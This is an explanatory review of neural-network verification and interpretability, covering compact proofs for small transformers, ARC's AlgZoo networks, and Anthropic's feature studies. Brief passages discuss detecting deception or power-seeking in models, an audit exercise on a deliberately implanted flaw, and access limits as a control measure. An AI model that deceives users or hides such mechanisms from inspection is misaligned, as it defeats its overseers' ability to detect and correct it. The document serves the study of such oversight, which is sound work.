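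A proof may also not hold exactly on the computer that runs the network, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round, as Ladner and colleagues point out. A network can therefore be correctly proved to have a safety property and still violate it by a tiny margin when it runs. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but does not refute another program's proof.

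The runner-up was a verifier called vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. If AI systems can write competitive verifiers, verification may improve quickly. But the competition is a limited check on such programs. A program loses 150 points for wrongly claiming to have proved a property and gains 10 for a right answer, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample.

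For a language model, there is the further difficulty that honesty, unlike an unchanged label, has no exact definition.

### The largest of four numbers

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula to bound, without examining the procedure it follows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much understanding that procedure shortens a proof of the network's performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, few enough to test them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of lists.

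Each network contains one *attention head*, which gives every number on the list a weight and passes on a mixture of the numbers in proportion to those weights. The networks share a simple procedure. The head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. On the list 10, 10, 10, 12, the 12 gets about 12 times as much weight as each 10, or 80% of the total. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order, accuracy did not fall.

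They then wrote programs that use this understanding to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's parameters.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without one averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

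For the list 5, 9, 30, 12, the method in the second row checks lists made from the largest number (30), the last number (12), and copies of either 5 or 9, but not both. If one of these one-layer networks handles all of those lists correctly, it must also handle the original list correctly. Because order matters little, the method can assume the worst order each time instead of trying them all. It also calculates shared intermediate results only once. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but its guarantee is about five percentage points lower.

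The second method would save more work on longer lists. There are 64^50 = 2^300 possible lists of fifty numbers from 0 to 63. According to Gross and colleagues' formula, the second method's work grows with the square of the list's length, so a list of fifty numbers would take about 156 times as much work as a list of four. The calculation would take seconds, but nobody has shown that the guarantee would still be useful at that length.

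Making the proof even shorter weakened the guarantee much more. The third method doesn't consider every combination of three numbers, which cuts the work by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The guarantee drops because the method bounds some parts of the network separately and assumes the worst case for each, even when those worst cases can't happen together.

The averaging trick recovers some of this loss. Suppose a network's score is the sum of 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0. If we minimise the two parts separately, we get 0 for the first, at y = 0, and −10 for the second, at y = 1, so we can guarantee only that the score is at least −10. But we can first average the second part over z, which gives −10y + 0.5, and move that average into the first part. The first part is then 0.5 for either value of y, and the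 second becomes z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. The guarantee is now 0, the true minimum. The person writing the proof can tell when this is worth doing if they know which quantities vary together.

Some errors have no pattern that a proof can use. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof that cannot rule out equal signs must allow for a total of 1. The gap widens when one layer's errors feed into the next. When Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of three matrices in the attention calculation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which left no useful guarantee. They expect these "compounding structureless errors" to be a serious obstacle in larger networks. A compact proof has to show why the remaining errors are harmless as well as what the main mechanism does.

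*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general test of explanations, in which a good explanation should yield a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. In one follow-up it lists, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied networks trained to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time brute force took. The speedup is modest, and the results for the other 55% show that an explanation may not carry over even to networks trained on the same task.

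### Networks of a few hundred parameters

Even very small trained networks can be hard to understand, which suggests that size is not the main reason networks are opaque. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published a collection of test cases called *AlgZoo*. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

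The smallest network ARC describes has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input. ARC divided the possible inputs into a few regions where the network is linear, compared the coefficients in each, and calculated that the network errs on about one input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers one at a time and updates 16 neurons after each. ARC could follow some of these. Two neurons, here called A and B, start at 0. After each new number x,

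new A = ReLU(A + B)
new B = ReLU(x − A − B)

If the numbers are 3, 1 and 5, the pair (A, B) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). Their sum is 3, then 3, then 5, which is the largest number so far at each step. Three more neurons calculate how far a similar maximum exceeds the latest number, and two of these maximums each leave out one recent number. Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections and fit no such description, so ARC can't explain why that network succeeds as often as it does.

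ARC's demanding standard is that an explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its parameters alone, at least as accurately as testing it on random lists would with the same amount of computation. For a full understanding, ARC also requires that the explanation rely on no more coincidences than training could have produced. The account of the ten-parameter network uses about 40 bits of coincidences, for example that two coefficients agree to within one part in 2^11. A list of every linear region would fail this requirement in a deeper network, because it would be far longer than the parameters it is meant to explain. Many researchers would be satisfied with less and count the description of A and B as real progress. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks in August 2026 as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

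A network with few parameters can still have a great many cases. The 432-parameter network applies 16 ReLUs ten times, so it has up to 2^160 on-off patterns. Someone could therefore argue that the number of cases makes the problem difficult after all.

Another ARC result counts against this. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random parameters and four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each network has about 330,000 parameters and up to 2^1024 patterns. They estimated a particular network's average output over random inputs without running it on any input, and their estimates were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. In some cases, sampling would have needed over 100 times as much computation to match their accuracy.

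The method is easiest to see for one ReLU whose input follows the standard bell curve. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by random sampling would take about 21,000 samples for a typical error of 1%. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so its input also closely follows a bell curve. Wu and colleagues track the averages, the correlations and some corrections from one layer to the next. They prove that for a fixed number of layers, and under some conditions on the activation function and the desired accuracy, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width.

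So size can make a network easier to analyse, much as a large volume of gas has a steadier pressure than a few molecules. ARC's small trained networks are difficult because training has given their parameters particular relationships. Treating the parameters as random therefore doesn't work, and no one has found a short description of those relationships. The comparison between random and trained networks is not perfect, since an average output is a simpler quantity than accuracy on a task. A larger trained network still takes more work to explain because it has more parts, but size can't be the whole reason trained networks are opaque.

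Wu and colleagues also found that their method's advantage over sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. If the method could be extended to trained language models, it might help with failures that happen once in a billion uses, which tests almost never catch. They have applied it to training only in simple settings, by having one network imitate a random one.

### Partial explanations of large models

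Researchers have explained some behaviours of models far larger than those in AlgZoo. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the representation affects the answer. By their own estimate, their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

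Later that year Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, explained how the same model breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters already on the line as a position along a curve, and compares this with the line width to determine whether the next word will fit.

These successes are compatible with ARC's failure because the two groups set different standards. Lindsey and Gurnee explain one behaviour well enough to change it deliberately. ARC wants to explain how often a network is right over all its inputs, including the effect of every neuron that fits no description. The Dallas study explains very little by that standard, since it doesn't predict how often the model gets capitals wrong.

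The relevant standard depends on the purpose. Investigators who find a mechanism for deceiving users have learned something important, even if they don't understand the rest of the network. If they find none, they can conclude little unless they searched the whole network.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopts the more modest purpose in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models, which would reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power, and said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably by 2027. As evidence, he described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams, some of them using interpretability tools, found it. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. Amodei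 also acknowledged that researchers had identified only a small fraction of the concepts inside these models, and he worried that models might become extremely powerful before the tools were ready.

### The principle of explanatory optimism

Amodei's hope depends on networks containing something that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless without it.

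The argument that a trained network might be understood from inside starts from its ability to generalise, which means giving good answers on data it has not seen. A network can do this only by using regularities in the data, and a regularity allows a shorter description. For example, one equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a table of a pendulum's positions, however long the table is. If a network has captured such regularities, its internal computations contain an explanation that researchers might extract. On this view, an explanation is faithful only if its intermediate steps closely match the network's. A sorting program that gives the same answers as a network by a different method would not explain the network.

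The argument is weakest where it infers that people can understand a description because it is short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or use collections of unreliable rules of thumb. ARC's 432-parameter network generalises to new lists, and its parameters would fit on a page, but reading them does not show why it is accurate.

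This doesn't refute the principle, which is that people can understand such networks, not that they already have. But that wording also makes it hard to see what would count against the principle. Wolfram's claim about irreducible systems is the opposite but has the same defect, since neither sets a deadline or an amount of work after which failure would matter. ARC's challenge is more useful because either someone will find a way to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, or failed attempts will accumulate over a long period, as they have for good ciphers.

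### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, holds that the effort to explain language models completely must fail. In the 1980s, the leading AI programs were *expert systems*. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as rules of the form "if this, then that". Cheng argues by contradiction:

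1. Suppose people could explain a language model fully.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that no such rules can capture.

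History gives some reason to doubt that a few thousand rules drawn from interviews with experts could replace a language model. Experts often can't say how they do what they do. Cheng gives the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text whose skill depends on many things at once, such as the angle of the wrist and the wear on the blade. Systems that learned from examples also succeeded at language and vision, where decades of hand-written rules had failed.

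But the record covers only the expert systems that people built. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had about 600 rules, and XCON, which chose components for computers, grew to more than 10,000. Their failure to match a language model does not show that every possible set of rules would fail, which is what Step 4 has to establish. Similarly, the failure of every chess program before 1997 to beat the world champion in a match did not show that no program could.

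Any language model's own program and parameters are a set of rules that matches it exactly. Each rule says to multiply two numbers, add a third, or set a negative result to 0, and a child could follow any one of them. Cheng would reply that nobody could understand trillions of such rules together, which is surely right but changes the meaning of "human-readable". If the term applies to each rule separately, step 4 is false. If it requires a person to grasp the whole set, then a complete explanation must be short, and the argument shows at most that no one has found a short one. Cheng comes close to granting this when he says that a sufficiently thick manual could in theory describe Cook Ding's skill, but that writing it is impossible in practice. To support that claim, he would need evidence about how much work writing the manual would take.

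The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. Even if no manageable set of rules covers everything a model does, the part that the rules miss might be worthless. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the simple procedure of attending to large numbers and copying them accounts for the useful behaviour, and the unexplained remainder was mostly small noise that contributed nothing. This example shows that the unexplainable part of a network need not be valuable. It doesn't show that the valuable parts of a language model are explainable, because finding the largest of four numbers is an easy task that needs no neural network.

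Lisa Schut and colleagues studied a harder task, chess. In 2025 they published an attempt to teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play better than any human. They looked inside its network for concepts that were absent from human games and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions and then did better on new positions of the same kind. The study was small, and it partly supports Cheng, since the grandmasters learned from examples instead of written rules. But it suggests that people can acquire some of what makes a superhuman system valuable.

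Cheng considers whether AI systems could supply the explanations that people can't. He rejects self-explanation because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and says that if a larger system did the explaining, it would need to be explained too. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about all numbers, and doesn't stop a program from printing its own complete code or correctly describing what one of its circuits does. The larger system also wouldn't need to be explained if people could check its explanation without understanding the system itself, as they can with a machine-checked proof and could with a compact proof of a network's accuracy.

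Cheng says that language and logic are discrete while networks are continuous, so a description in words must lose something. But a network on a digital computer is also discrete, since each parameter is stored in a fixed number of bits. A discrete formula can also describe a continuous process precisely, as the pendulum equation does. Losing some detail need not matter, since a coarse-grained description can predict large-scale features perfectly while leaving out nearly everything else.

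Cheng thinks interpretability research should concentrate on the most dangerous blind spots. For safety, he recommends relying less on a model's good intentions and more on limiting what it can access, as countries protect nuclear weapons with physical barriers and rules requiring several people to act together. That advice doesn't depend on his argument about expert systems, because nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to rule out a dangerous mechanism. Amodei and ARC would agree with him about this limitation.
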